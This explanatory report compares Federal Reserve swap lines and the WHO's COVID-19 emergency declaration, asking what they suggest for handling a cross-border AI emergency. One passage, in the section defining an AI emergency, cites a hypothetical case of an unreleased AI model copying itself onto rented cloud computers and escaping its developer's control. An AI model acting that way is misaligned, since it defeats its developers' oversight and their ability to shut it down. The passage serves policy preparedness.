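# Cross-border crisis coordination: Federal Reserve swap lines, the WHO's emergency declaration and what they suggest for an AI emergency

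## What does it take to handle an emergency that crosses borders?

Cross-border crisis coordination is the work that governments, central banks and international organisations do when a harm that starts in one country threatens people in others. Bank panics, epidemics, nuclear accidents and computer worms have all called for it. Because no world government exists to take charge, either a national body acts beyond its own territory or an international organisation tries to get its member states to act together. The US Federal Reserve did the first when it lent dollars to foreign central banks in the financial crisis of 2007–08 and again in 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) attempted the second during COVID-19. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to look to both for guidance. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham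 House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the financial crisis and the pandemic to ask what might follow a crisis caused by AI.

### Four jobs

Handling an emergency involves noticing the hazard, declaring an emergency, acting against it and paying for it, and these jobs often fall to different people. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypted files and demanded bitcoin for their release, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service noticed it when they lost access to their files, and some shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. That evening an independent security researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name, which did not require anyone to declare an emergency. The victims bore the cost, which Wilkinson and colleagues put at £92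 million for the health service and about $8 billion worldwide.

Whether anyone notices an emergency depends on who holds the evidence. A shortage of money quickly shows up in the price of borrowing, though this gives only a partial view. With a new disease, local doctors see the first patients and their government decides what to pass on. With AI, the evidence may be split between the developer and the public. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tried them on ten cases. They found that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model, but not see the resulting harm because it happens outside the developer's systems. The public may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. Truby, in *The World Is Not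 Prepared for an AI Emergency*, imagines failing card payments and ambulances sent to the wrong address, which would at first look like an ordinary outage. Proof that an AI system played a part might come later or never.

An emergency declaration sets aside normal procedure. It requires someone with the authority to make it and a threshold for doing so. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that governments can block joint action by disagreeing about where a threshold lies or whether events have crossed it, citing climate negotiations as an example. A central bank can avoid much of that argument because it can lend as soon as its own committee approves.

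Responding to an emergency requires control of whatever stops the harm. In a financial panic, that is money. In an epidemic, it is hospitals, laboratories and border posts, and national governments own nearly all of them. In an AI emergency, it might be access to the model and the computers it runs on, and private companies own most of those.

Paying for the response can be the slowest part of handling an emergency. A central bank issues the currency it lends, but the WHO cannot create money. On 13 March 2020, six weeks after declaring COVID-19 an emergency, it launched a fund to collect donations from individuals, companies and institutions.

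For AI, the gaps begin well before the question of who pays. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, reported on an Athens roundtable about serious AI incidents. Its main findings include inconsistent definitions of an incident, detection that comes too late and response capacity that "exists on paper only".

### Why banks abroad need dollars

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and influences the cost of borrowing it. The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. Central banks matter in a crisis because ordinary banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they depend on their own lenders to keep renewing their loans. If those lenders all refuse in the same week, even a sound bank can run out of cash. It then has to sell what it owns at whatever price it can get, which lowers the value of what other banks own and spreads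 the trouble. A central bank can act as a lender of last resort, lending in a panic when no private lender will, because it cannot run out of its own currency. A long-standing objection is that banks that expect a rescue will take larger risks, and regulators try to limit this by supervising them in quieter times.

The arrangement works as long as a bank's debts are in the currency of its home central bank, but many are not. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research centre for central banks, reports in *US dollar funding* (2020) that the United States accounts for about a quarter of global economic activity, while around half of all cross-border loans and international debt securities are in dollars. About half of international trade is also invoiced in dollars. Banks based in Europe, Japan and elsewhere do most of the dollar lending outside the United States, which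 the IMF (2018) put at $7 trillion.

Those banks mostly lack an American bank's large base of ordinary customers with dollar deposits. Some own subsidiaries in the United States that hold such deposits, but they cannot easily lend that money elsewhere. They rely instead on deposits from other banks, on commercial paper (short-term IOUs sold to investors) and on swaps, in which they exchange their own currency for dollars for a fixed period. This short-term borrowing is called dollar funding. For example, a German bank might lend dollars to a shipping company for five years and borrow the money three months at a time. It would then have to find a lender about twenty times before the company repays. If nobody will lend on one of those dates, the bank still owes dollars, and the European Central Bank can create only euros.

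Banks headquartered outside the United States had $13 trillion of dollar liabilities at the end of 2019, nearly as much as before the 2007–08 crisis, according to the BIS's *Global Banks' Dollar Funding Needs And Central Bank Swap Lines* (2020). A March 2026 BIS report says that banks actively manage their dollar risks, but that shortages grow worse when banks rely on "flighty" funding for their assets.

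The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains that the Fed gets involved because strains in dollar funding overseas can disrupt financial conditions in the United States, given the dollar's role in world markets. The Fed responds with swap lines, agreements under which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the borrower's own currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the same rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own country and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay.

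### What a treaty organisation can order

Like most international organisations, the WHO gets its powers from a treaty, and it has no police and no power to tax. For outbreaks, that treaty is the International Health Regulations (IHR), which set out what states must report to the WHO and what the WHO may recommend. Munoz Tellez (2025), of the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, describes the regulations as legally binding on all member states, although a state may enter reservations.

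However, while states have a legal duty to report, the useful part is what they do next, and that is largely up to them. The treaty, as quoted by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, defines the measures that the WHO recommends in an emergency as "non-binding advice". Lawyers writing in ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law, agree that these recommendations do not legally bind states, but add that they can serve as a benchmark for the measures that states adopt. A government that departs from the advice may therefore have to explain itself, but it faces no penalty. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the WHO had no means of enforcing even the binding duties when COVID-19 arrived. A government that dislikes the arrangement can also leave, as the United States has since done.

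### The two cases

Between 12 December 2007 and 29 October 2008, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that authorises swap lines, approved dollar lines for 14 foreign central banks. By the time the lines expired on 1 February 2010, the borrowers had completed every transaction on the agreed terms. Dollar strains returned that spring, and in May the committee reopened lines with five of the 14. The pandemic brought another scramble for dollars, and foreign central banks' use of the lines peaked at $449 billion in May 2020.

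The WHO's case begins on 31 December 2019, when the health commission of Wuhan, in China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. On 30 January 2020 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that the regulations allow him to raise after taking expert advice. On 11 March the organisation described COVID-19 as a "pandemic", a word that had no legal force under the regulations of the time. The WHO (2020) calls this second step an assessment and attributes it to concern about the spread and severity of the disease and about "alarming levels of inaction". Accounts of the pandemic often conflate the two announcements. Dating the alarm to March makes the WHO look six weeks slower than it was and leaves out the fact that many governments had done little in response to the January declaration.

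In early 2020, both systems were dealing with the consequences of the same virus under the same governments, which makes them a better comparison than two crises from different decades. A general decline in goodwill between countries, for instance, cannot by itself explain why dollars moved and health measures did not.

### What would count as an AI emergency

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a chatbot telling one patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. An international AI emergency is an AI incident whose harm is spreading, or may soon spread, across borders faster than ordinary diplomacy can respond.

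Mengesha and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers anyone would need to stop it, such as the power to compel cloud companies to open their systems or to order a shutdown. If the rented computers were in three countries, each country would have its own answers to these questions.

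The other case is real and began in December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started producing sexualised images of real people, including minors, for users who uploaded photographs. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes a fragmented response in which Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans while regulators elsewhere announced investigations. Each image harmed one person or a few, and Gomez and colleagues found that the case met their standard for international escalation only when they counted the images together.

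Under Truby's definition, an AI emergency must risk severe cross-border harm that "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". This excludes by definition every emergency that one government or company could stop alone, but whether such emergencies exist is an empirical question. WannaCry, which one man halted, might not have qualified. The definition also covers events where officials only suspect that AI is involved, and that part is worth keeping.

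Thresholds based on damage also miss emergencies that haven't caused harm yet, such as an AI model that escaped an hour ago. California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. Gomez and colleagues instead escalate a few kinds of event immediately, including loss of developer control, whether or not harm has followed. They borrowed the idea from the health regulations, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. The words "or may soon" in the definition above serve the same purpose, but they leave room for officials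 to disagree about what is coming.

### How far two cases can take the argument

The comparison can help identify the conditions under which countries act together quickly. It is most reliable for refuting general claims, since one counterexample is enough. The swap lines show that fast cross-border help doesn't require a treaty, and the COVID-19 pandemic in the spring of 2020 shows that a binding treaty with a formal procedure for declaring an emergency isn't sufficient to produce action.

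The difference between the 2008 and COVID-19 responses is harder to explain. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success of the 2008 response to four conditions that held at once: the harm fell on all the major economies, institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act. In their account, COVID-19 did not meet these conditions. This is plausible, but when several conditions change together between cases, nobody can tell which of them made the difference, or whether something else did, such as the fact that a central bank can create dollars but nobody can create immunity by decree. They also chose their cases (WannaCry is the third) partly for the diversity of the responses, and they are most interested in whether a crisis leaves lasting rules, which is a separate question from how quick the response was.

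It is also not settled that these are the right precedents. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past disasters for the same purpose, finds no consensus on which of them, if any, are most relevant to AI. Familiar cases also make it harder to imagine different ones. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for it. COVID-19 was also a respiratory pandemic, but people without symptoms spread it, and the plans had not allowed for that. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should work out which capabilities they would need across many scenarios, because they can do that more reliably than they can guess which scenario will arrive. For the same reason, it is safer to compare the Federal Reserve and the WHO by who could notice an emergency, declare it, act on it and pay for the response than to treat a runaway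 model as a kind of virus or bank run.

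## How does a Federal Reserve swap line work, and who can approve one?

A swap line lets a foreign central bank lend dollars to its banks when nobody else will, as it already does in its own currency. The two central banks divide the work and the risk of each draw.

### A draw, step by step

Suppose several banks in the euro area cannot renew their dollar borrowing, and the European Central Bank (ECB) decides it needs $10 billion for seven days. The New York Fed's *U.S. Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2014) requires the ECB to give at least one business day's notice, though it can request overnight funds as late as 8 a.m. New York time on the same day. The two sides agree on the amount, exchange rate, interest rate and dates, then confirm them over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments.

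If a euro costs $1.25 on the day of the swap, $10 billion is worth €8 billion. The ECB credits €8 billion to the New York Fed's account at the ECB, and the New York Fed credits $10 billion to the ECB's account in New York. Neither has to raise the money, because each is crediting its own currency to an account on its own books.

The ECB then offers the dollars to banks, often by auction. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions*, the foreign central bank decides which institutions may borrow, how to divide the dollars among them and what collateral to accept. The German bank with the five-year shipping loan might pledge bonds and use the dollars to repay a lender that won't renew its loan. The Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains that the dollars move from the ECB's account in New York to the account of the bank that handles the German bank's dollar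 transactions.

A week later the German bank repays the ECB, and the ECB returns the $10 billion with interest. At an illustrative rate of 4% and the contract's 360-day year, the interest is $10 billion × 0.04 × 7/360, or about $7.8 million. The New York Fed pays no interest on the euros it held.

| | The ECB hands over | The New York Fed hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | €8 billion | $10 billion |
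| Day 7 | $10 billion, plus about $7.8 million in interest | €8 billion |

The two sides reverse the swap on day 7 at the exchange rate from day 0, whatever has happened in the market. This protects the New York Fed from a currency loss but also rules out a gain. If the euro has fallen to $1.20, the New York Fed still gets its $10 billion back. If it has risen to $1.30, the New York Fed returns the €8 billion, now worth $10.4 billion, for $10 billion.

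If the German bank fails during the week, the ECB sells the bonds and absorbs any remaining loss. It still owes the New York Fed the full amount, because the Federal Reserve has no contract with the German bank. The Federal Reserve's risk is that the ECB does not pay. Under the contract, any shortfall rolls into a new overnight swap on the same terms, which the New York Fed can start on the ECB's behalf. The ECB must put up more euros for the new swap. If that fails, the New York Fed may keep the euros, valued at the current market rate. At $1.20 per euro, €8 billion would cover $9.6 billion of the debt, leaving the New York Fed $400 million short before interest.

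*The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, Perry's 2020 article in the Columbia Law Review, treats a swap line as a secured loan with the foreign currency as collateral. This collateral is unusual because the borrower issues it and keeps it on its own books. If the ECB, for example, refused to honour its obligations, the euros would give the Federal Reserve little protection, so the loan is about as safe as the central bank that borrows. That is one reason the Federal Reserve is selective about its partners.

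The Federal Reserve also agrees not to lend or invest the currency it receives. If it put €8 billion into European markets, more euros would be in circulation than the ECB had planned for, and the ECB would have to offset the excess.

However, the Federal Reserve's distance from the final borrowers also means that it does not know who they are. At a congressional hearing in 2009, Representative Alan Grayson asked Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, which institutions had received the dollars lent through the swap lines. According to Perry, Bernanke said he did not know.

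### Why the loan costs more than the market rate

The interest rate on a draw is a benchmark plus a fixed margin. The benchmark is the dollar overnight index swap (OIS) rate, which reflects the average overnight borrowing cost that traders expect over the life of the loan and, despite its name, is unrelated to swap lines. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), a briefing by the US Congress's research staff, gives the margin as 0.25 percentage points from March 2020, down from 0.5. In the example, a benchmark of 3.75% would bring the ECB's rate to 4%, and the margin would account for about $486,000 of the $7.8 million. These figures are realistic for late 2026, since the FOMC held its main policy rate at 3.75% to 4.00% that October, according to *U.S. FOMC Meeting Minutes (October 28, 2026)* (Rai, 2026).

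Economists call a rate above the market rate a penalty rate, although it is meant to steer banks rather than punish them. In ordinary times a sound bank can borrow dollars at close to the benchmark, so it has no reason to pay the penalty rate. In a panic, private lenders may charge one or two percentage points above the benchmark, or may refuse to lend at all, and the central bank's dollars become the cheapest available. When private rates fall again, banks return to their usual lenders on their own. Perry describes this happening in 2009, when foreign banks found cheaper dollars elsewhere and demand for the lines fell.

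The margin also helps with the worry that banks will take more risks if they expect a rescue. A bank that planned to rely on the swap line would keep paying more for dollars than a competitor with steadier funding. But the penalty is only a quarter of a percentage point, which may not deter a bank that is betting on surviving a crisis.

The idea goes back to Walter Bagehot, the English journalist who argued in 1873 that a central bank in a panic should lend freely, at a high rate, against collateral that was good before the panic began. He left open how high the rate should be, and the Federal Reserve has changed how it sets the rate several times. At first there was no fixed margin, and the ECB lent its dollars at the lowest successful bid in the Federal Reserve's latest auction for banks in the United States. By 2011 the margin was one percentage point, and on 30 November that year the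 central banks halved it.

Foreign banks made little use of the lines in the 18 months before that cut and borrowed much more afterwards. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*, part of a Yale collection of case studies on financial crises, Bernanke told members of the House of Representatives that the lower price had let foreign central banks charge their own banks less for dollars. Some of the extra borrowing would probably have happened anyway, because the euro area's debt crisis was also near its worst that winter. Still, if a line is too expensive, banks may sell assets to raise cash instead of using it. The Federal Reserve cut the margin again in March 2020, and Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines* describes the purpose as encouraging central banks to use the lines while many investors were selling dollar securities.

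### Who says yes

The FOMC decides whether to open a swap line. It has twelve voting seats, seven for the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and five for presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The New York Fed signs the contract on the committee's instructions, and the foreign central bank needs the approval of its own policy board. Congress does not vote, and the Senate has no treaty to consider, because the agreement is between central banks rather than governments. The contract with the European Central Bank is eight pages long, whereas private swap contracts can run to hundreds. It names no court and no governing law, which suggests that neither side expects to sue the other.

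The committee can also hand the decision to a smaller group. On 16 September 2008 it allowed its foreign currency subcommittee to open new lines as needed. Members understood this to cover the central banks of the main industrial countries and left requests from emerging economies to the full committee. For the standing lines, under a resolution of October 2013, the chair and the subcommittee approve draws and consult the whole FOMC before the first draw "if possible". They can leave later routine draws to the official who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations, in consultation with the chair.

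A swap line does not give the foreign central bank a right to dollars. The Congressional Research Service writes that central banks can draw on the standing lines "as needed", but the euro contract provides for swaps only "at such times as they mutually agree". The Federal Reserve says either side may turn down a request at any time. A swap line is best understood as a contract that sets the terms in advance, with a strong expectation that requests will be approved.

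### Is Section 14 enough?

The Federal Reserve's legal authority for swap lines is Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, the 1913 law that created the central bank. The section deals with buying and selling in the open market and does not mention swap lines. The argument that it covers them dates from 1962, when they served a different purpose. The United States had promised to exchange foreign central banks' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and by 1960 it owed more dollars abroad than its gold could cover. The Federal Reserve wanted to use swaps to protect foreign central banks against a fall in the dollar's value, so that they would keep their dollars. Its lawyer, Howard Hackley, had to find a legal basis for this.

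Hackley conceded that the law contained no "explicit and clear authority" for foreign currency operations. He relied instead on Section 14, which lets Reserve Banks deal in gold and trade cable transfers, the usual way to buy foreign currency in 1913. It also lets them open accounts abroad "wheresoever it may be deemed best" for handling bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay that merchants used in trade. Hackley read that phrase as limiting where the accounts could be, but not what else the Federal Reserve might use them for. In 1933 the Federal Reserve Board had taken the narrower view that such accounts were only for bills of exchange and the other open-market dealings listed in Section 14.

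An obvious alternative was to ask Congress for a clear power, but the Treasury's general counsel, Robert Knight, advised against it because members had varied ideas about the Federal Reserve and might attach unpredictable amendments.

Perry argues that Hackley's reading was strained in 1962 and has become more strained since. A private contract with the institution that issues a currency is hard to describe as an open-market purchase. The purpose of the lines has also changed, from protecting the American gold stock to lending, through foreign central banks, to commercial banks that the Federal Reserve does not supervise. Perry cites the legal scholar Colleen Baker, who thinks the lines look more like the Federal Reserve's direct loans to American banks than like open-market trading.

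The Federal Reserve holds that Section 14 gives it enough authority, and that Congress has tacitly accepted this because it has known about the lines since 1962 and has not restricted them. The best evidence for this position is a 1980 law that let the Federal Reserve invest the foreign currency it held, which implies that it was allowed to hold some. Perry replies that failing to object is different from consenting. He also points to a 1983 hearing on the 1980 law, which Congress held because members feared that the Federal Reserve might become a lender of last resort to foreign institutions. Charles Partee, a Federal Reserve governor, assured them that there were ample safeguards against using the law to help foreign governments in financial difficulty. The swap lines have since made the Federal Reserve a lender of last resort to foreign banks, which is part of what the members had feared.

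The strongest legislative evidence is from 2010, and it can support either side. When Congress rewrote the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers in the Dodd–Frank Act, the swap lines had been public for two and a half years and had at one point made up a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets, yet Congress did not change Section 14. Perry is right that the act does not clearly approve the lines, but Congress had an ideal opportunity to stop them if it objected.

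Perry would prefer Congress to authorise the lines explicitly. Failing that, he wants the Federal Reserve to move them to Section 13(3), the emergency power that Dodd–Frank amended. This would have several consequences:

- The lines could exist only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", so they could not be standing lines.
- Five members of the Federal Reserve Board would have to vote in favour, and the Treasury Secretary would have to approve in advance.
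- The Federal Reserve would have to report to two congressional committees within seven days and name the recipients, whom it does not currently know.
- It could not lend to insolvent firms, although it has no means of stopping a foreign central bank from doing so with the dollars.

Perry acknowledges that the reporting rule also carries a risk, because if the public learns which banks have borrowed, people may assume that those banks are weak and pull their money out. He weighs these drawbacks against the benefit of accountability, since deciding which countries get emergency dollars resembles foreign policy, and elected officials usually answer for foreign policy. He also thinks it unfair that American firms other than banks can get emergency loans only in a crisis while foreign institutions have access to dollars all the time. The comparison is slightly inexact, since the institutions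 that borrow through the lines are mainly banks, and American banks can also borrow from the Federal Reserve in ordinary times.

Perry's case against Section 14 is more convincing than his case for Section 13(3). The emergency power in Section 13(3) allows the Federal Reserve to "discount" notes, drafts and bills of exchange, meaning to lend against them, and Perry assumes that a currency swap would qualify. That is also a generous reading of an old text. He warns that if the Federal Reserve relies on weak legal authority, it could lose the lines in a public backlash. But when a backlash came after 2008, Congress cut back Section 13(3), the power with the clearer legal basis. The swap lines may have escaped because few people had heard of them, which isn't a reliable protection, but the episode doesn't show that a firmer legal basis would protect them.

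The Treasury's approval would be the most important change, because it would give a member of the president's cabinet a veto over every line. The administration could gain some of that influence without a change in the law. Kevin Warsh, who became the Federal Reserve's chair in 2026, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in writing that Fed officials are not owed the same deference on international finance as on monetary policy, and that the Fed would work with the administration and Congress on such questions. Reuters described the exchange in a May 2026 report, whose French version is titled *Des responsables de la Réserve fédérale américaine proposent de prolonger les lignes*.

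### Why five lines have no expiry date

The Federal Reserve let most of its swap lines lapse in the 1990s because nobody was using them. By the end of 1998, after the European lines had been idle for some 15 years, only those with Canada and Mexico remained. During the debate two years earlier, Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, had argued against giving up the means of supplying dollars abroad until the committee was sure it had an alternative. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve had to set up new 30-day lines with the ECB and the Bank of England. It had to set up lines again in December 2007, and again in May 2010, three months after the previous set had expired.

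The 2010 lines were also temporary, and the committee kept extending them. On 31 October 2013, the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan, the Bank of Canada and the Swiss National Bank announced that their lines would become standing lines, in place until further notice. They said they wanted to end uncertainty in the markets about whether and when they would renew the lines. Banks could then make three-month dollar loans without worrying that the lines would expire before the loans were repaid.

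Little else changed, except that the Canadian line lost its $30 billion limit, leaving it uncapped like the others. The six central banks also made permanent a set of lines among themselves that let each one supply any of the six currencies to its own banks. Apart from small tests, the Federal Reserve has never drawn on the lines that would give it foreign currency. Either side can end the euro contract with six months' notice, and any swap still outstanding when the contract ends continues until the borrower repays it.

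The FOMC still reviews the lines every year, although the central banks meant the standing arrangements of 2013 to end questions about renewal and term. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for April 2026 describe the meeting as the usual time for renewal and record a staff recommendation to keep all five lines. According to Reuters, a few participants suggested a term longer than a year, saying it would be better for financial stability.

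## How fast did the Federal Reserve act in 2007–08 and 2020, and did it help?

The Federal Reserve took four months to open its first swap lines of the financial crisis. In 2020 it made its main changes within two weeks. Both figures depend on when the count starts, because dollar funding can be tight for months before it fails.

### Four months, then three days

Accounts of the financial crisis usually begin on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage debt because it could no longer value them. Banks grew wary of lending to each other, especially in dollars. The Federal Reserve had no swap line with any European central bank at the time, and it announced the first two 125 days later, on 12 December. According to a Federal Reserve press release (2007), the ECB could draw up to $20 billion and the Swiss National Bank up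 to $4 billion, for up to six months. The ECB's *Measures designed to address elevated pressures in short-term funding markets* (2007) lists 17 December as the first day for bids and 20 December as the day of payment, so banks in the euro area received the first of these dollars 133 days after BNP Paribas froze the funds.

The Federal Reserve had arranged swap lines within days of the September 2001 attacks, so the time needed to draft contracts is unlikely to explain the delay in 2007. The more likely reason is that most banks could still borrow dollars that autumn, though at a higher price. In December, the central banks described the problem as "elevated pressures".

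Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the pressure became a panic. Three days later, at 3 a.m. Washington time, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a $180 billion expansion of its swap lines. It doubled the ECB's limit to $110 billion, raised the Swiss limit to $27 billion, and opened new lines for Japan ($60 billion), Britain ($40 billion) and Canada ($10 billion). By the end of the month Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden had lines too. On 29 September the Federal Reserve raised the combined limit from $290 billion to $620 billion.

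Two weeks later the committee removed the limits for its largest partners. From 13 October the Bank of England, the ECB and the Swiss National Bank could draw whatever their banks asked for, and the Bank of Japan could do so from the following day. This was a bigger change than another increase. When dollars are limited, each bank has a reason to bid early and ask for more than it needs, in case the money runs out. A central bank removes that reason by promising to meet every bid at a fixed price.

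New Zealand received a line on 28 October. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore received lines of $30 billion each the next day. MercoPress' *Fed swap lines with Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore* (2008) described this as the first time the effort had reached emerging economies. These four lines came 44 days after Lehman's failure and 447 days after the trouble began in August 2007.

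| Date | Step | Days since the start of the strain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | First lines, for the ECB and Switzerland | 125 (from 9 August 2007) |
| 18 September 2008 | Larger limits; new lines for Japan, Britain and Canada | 3 (from Lehman's failure) |
| 29 September 2008 | Total limit more than doubled to $620 billion | 14 |
| 13–14 October 2008 | No limit for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | 28–29 |
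| 29 October 2008 | Lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore | 44 |
| 15 March 2020 | Lower price and three-month loans on the standing lines | 6 (from 9 March 2020) |
| 19 March 2020 | Nine temporary lines | 10 |
| 20 March 2020 | Announcement of daily auctions | 11 |

### Why 2020 went faster

The start date for 2020 is also a matter of judgement. Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) write in *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility*, a New York Fed staff report, that conditions began to worsen at the end of February and became severe around mid-March. The sharp price rises began in the week of 9 March. Counting from the end of February adds nine days to each of the 2020 figures in the table, but the response was still much faster than in 2007.

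On Sunday 15 March 2020, the Federal Reserve and the five central banks with standing lines cut the price of dollars, as the previous section described, and began offering 84-day loans alongside the usual seven-day ones. On 19 March the FOMC opened temporary lines with nine more central banks. On Friday 20 March the six central banks announced that they would auction seven-day loans daily instead of weekly, and they began on Monday 23 March.

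The first of these steps needed no new contract because the standing lines already existed. European central banks were already taking bids every Wednesday and paying out every Thursday, so the first dollars at the lower price reached banks on 19 March, four days after the announcement. In December 2007, the first dollars had arrived eight days after the announcement. The temporary lines went to nine central banks that had all held lines in 2008. The 2020 limits were $60 billion each for Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and $30 billion each for Denmark, New Zealand and Norway, twice their 2008 maximums.

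The Federal Reserve can also move quickly without a line already open. In September 2008 Japan, Britain and Canada went from no line to a working one in three days, because the committee could copy the contract it had used with the ECB for nine months. Experience and a contract to copy may matter as much as a standing line. In 2020 the standing lines did not relieve the strain by themselves. Banks could bid for dollars at the old price in early March, but the amount outstanding on 18 March was close to zero. Demand rose sharply after the price fell and the panic deepened.

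### Who drew the dollars

Use of the swap lines peaked in December 2008, when foreign central banks had $583 billion outstanding, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other counts differ because they use different dates and data. *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*, an article by the financial research firm Exante Data, gives $554 billion based on month-end figures, while Choi and colleagues report $598 billion. The 2020 peak was $449 billion, on 27 May.

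The total peaked lower in 2020 than in 2008 but rose about as fast, growing by $439 billion over March and April 2020, compared with $432 billion over September and October 2008. Four central banks drew $206 billion in the week to 25 March 2020. On 24 March, Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion from the Bank of Japan, breaking the one-day record of $50 billion set in October 2008.

Japan was the largest user of the swap lines in 2020. The Bank of Japan's drawings peaked at $226 billion, about half the total and equal to 4.4% of the country's annual output. The Bank of Japan and the ECB together accounted for about 82% of the overall peak. In 2008–09 the euro area had drawn more than Japan. Choi and colleagues attribute the change to the growth of Japanese banks' dollar business over the decade between, and to Japanese insurers, which owned large amounts of American securities and wanted to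 hedge against exchange-rate swings.

The nine central banks with temporary lines drew much less. Their combined drawings peaked at $47 billion, compared with $96 billion in the earlier crisis. South Korea drew the most of the nine. Brazil, New Zealand and Canada, which has a standing line, did not draw in either crisis. An unused line may still help, since lenders who know a country can get dollars have less reason to withdraw theirs, but drawings cannot measure that effect.

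Some of the dollars came back to the United States. When the pandemic closed businesses, American companies drew on credit they had prearranged with the US branches of foreign banks, and the branches had to find the money. Choi and colleagues summarise a study of these branches by Nicola Cetorelli and two colleagues at the New York Fed. After the central banks improved the terms of the standing lines, funding from parent banks rose more at branches with greater needs, provided the parent could get dollars from its own central bank. Early in the 2007–08 crisis, the money had moved the other way, from US branches to their European parents. The 2020 episode supports the Federal Reserve's claim that it opens the lines partly to protect borrowers at home.

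### The comparison with the IMF

Governments that run short of foreign currency traditionally turn to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Exante Data finds that the Federal Reserve lent faster and on a larger scale than the IMF in both crises. In 2020, drawings on the nine temporary swap lines alone peaked at $47.3 billion, slightly more than the IMF's net new lending of $46.6 billion over the whole year. Drawings on all swap lines rose during March and April by about nine times the IMF's figure for the year. Exante Data puts the total owed to the IMF in December 2020 at $100 billion, leaving out Argentina and the euro area, whose loans it treats as exceptional.

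Central banks also repaid swap drawings faster than countries repay IMF loans. Swap drawings fell below $100 billion by 6 August 2020 and below $10 billion by early October, while IMF loans build up slowly and run for years.

Exante Data concludes that the crises pushed the IMF towards the edge of the system "when it matters most". The figures support this for the amount lent, but not for how much the loans mattered to borrowers. For the nine temporary swap lines, the comparison is between the highest balance on one day and the IMF's net lending over a year, and the difference is small. The Federal Reserve lends for up to three months to central banks whose commercial banks need cash, while the IMF lends to governments, many of them in countries with no swap line. A loan of $1 billion can matter more to a small country that has lost access to private lenders than $100 billion does to Japan.

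### How to tell whether the lines worked

Economists measure a dollar shortage by comparing the cost of two ways to get dollars. A British bank can borrow dollars directly, or it can borrow pounds and swap them for dollars with a private dealer, agreeing in advance on the exchange rate for swapping back. In calm markets the two methods cost almost the same, but in a shortage the second costs more. The difference, called the cross-currency basis or a deviation from covered interest parity, shows how much extra a bank will pay for dollars.

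Gap = cost of dollars obtained by borrowing pounds and swapping them − cost of borrowing dollars directly

A swap line should put a ceiling on the gap. Suppose a British bank can borrow dollars from the Bank of England at 0.5 percentage points above the benchmark, while private dealers are charging 0.8 points for dollars obtained with pounds. The bank can take the central bank's dollars, swap them with someone who needs them, deposit the pounds it receives at the Bank of England, and keep about 0.3 points with almost no risk. As banks do this, they add dollars to the market until the gap falls to about 0.5. If the home central bank pays less on deposits than its main policy rate, the trade earns less and the ceiling is correspondingly higher:

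Gap ≤ margin on the swap line + (home central bank's policy rate − the rate it pays on deposits)

This follows from the terms of the lines, provided banks are free to make the trade, but it does not show that the Federal Reserve ended either panic. The lines opened when conditions were at their worst, so the gap could have fallen afterwards because of the lines, because panics eventually fade, or because of other rescue measures, which often came in the same announcement. On 12 December 2007, the Federal Reserve also started the Term Auction Facility, which lent dollars to banks in the United States, including the American branches of foreign banks. On 29 September 2008, it enlarged the swap lines and tripled the supply of the facility's 84-day loans to $225 billion.

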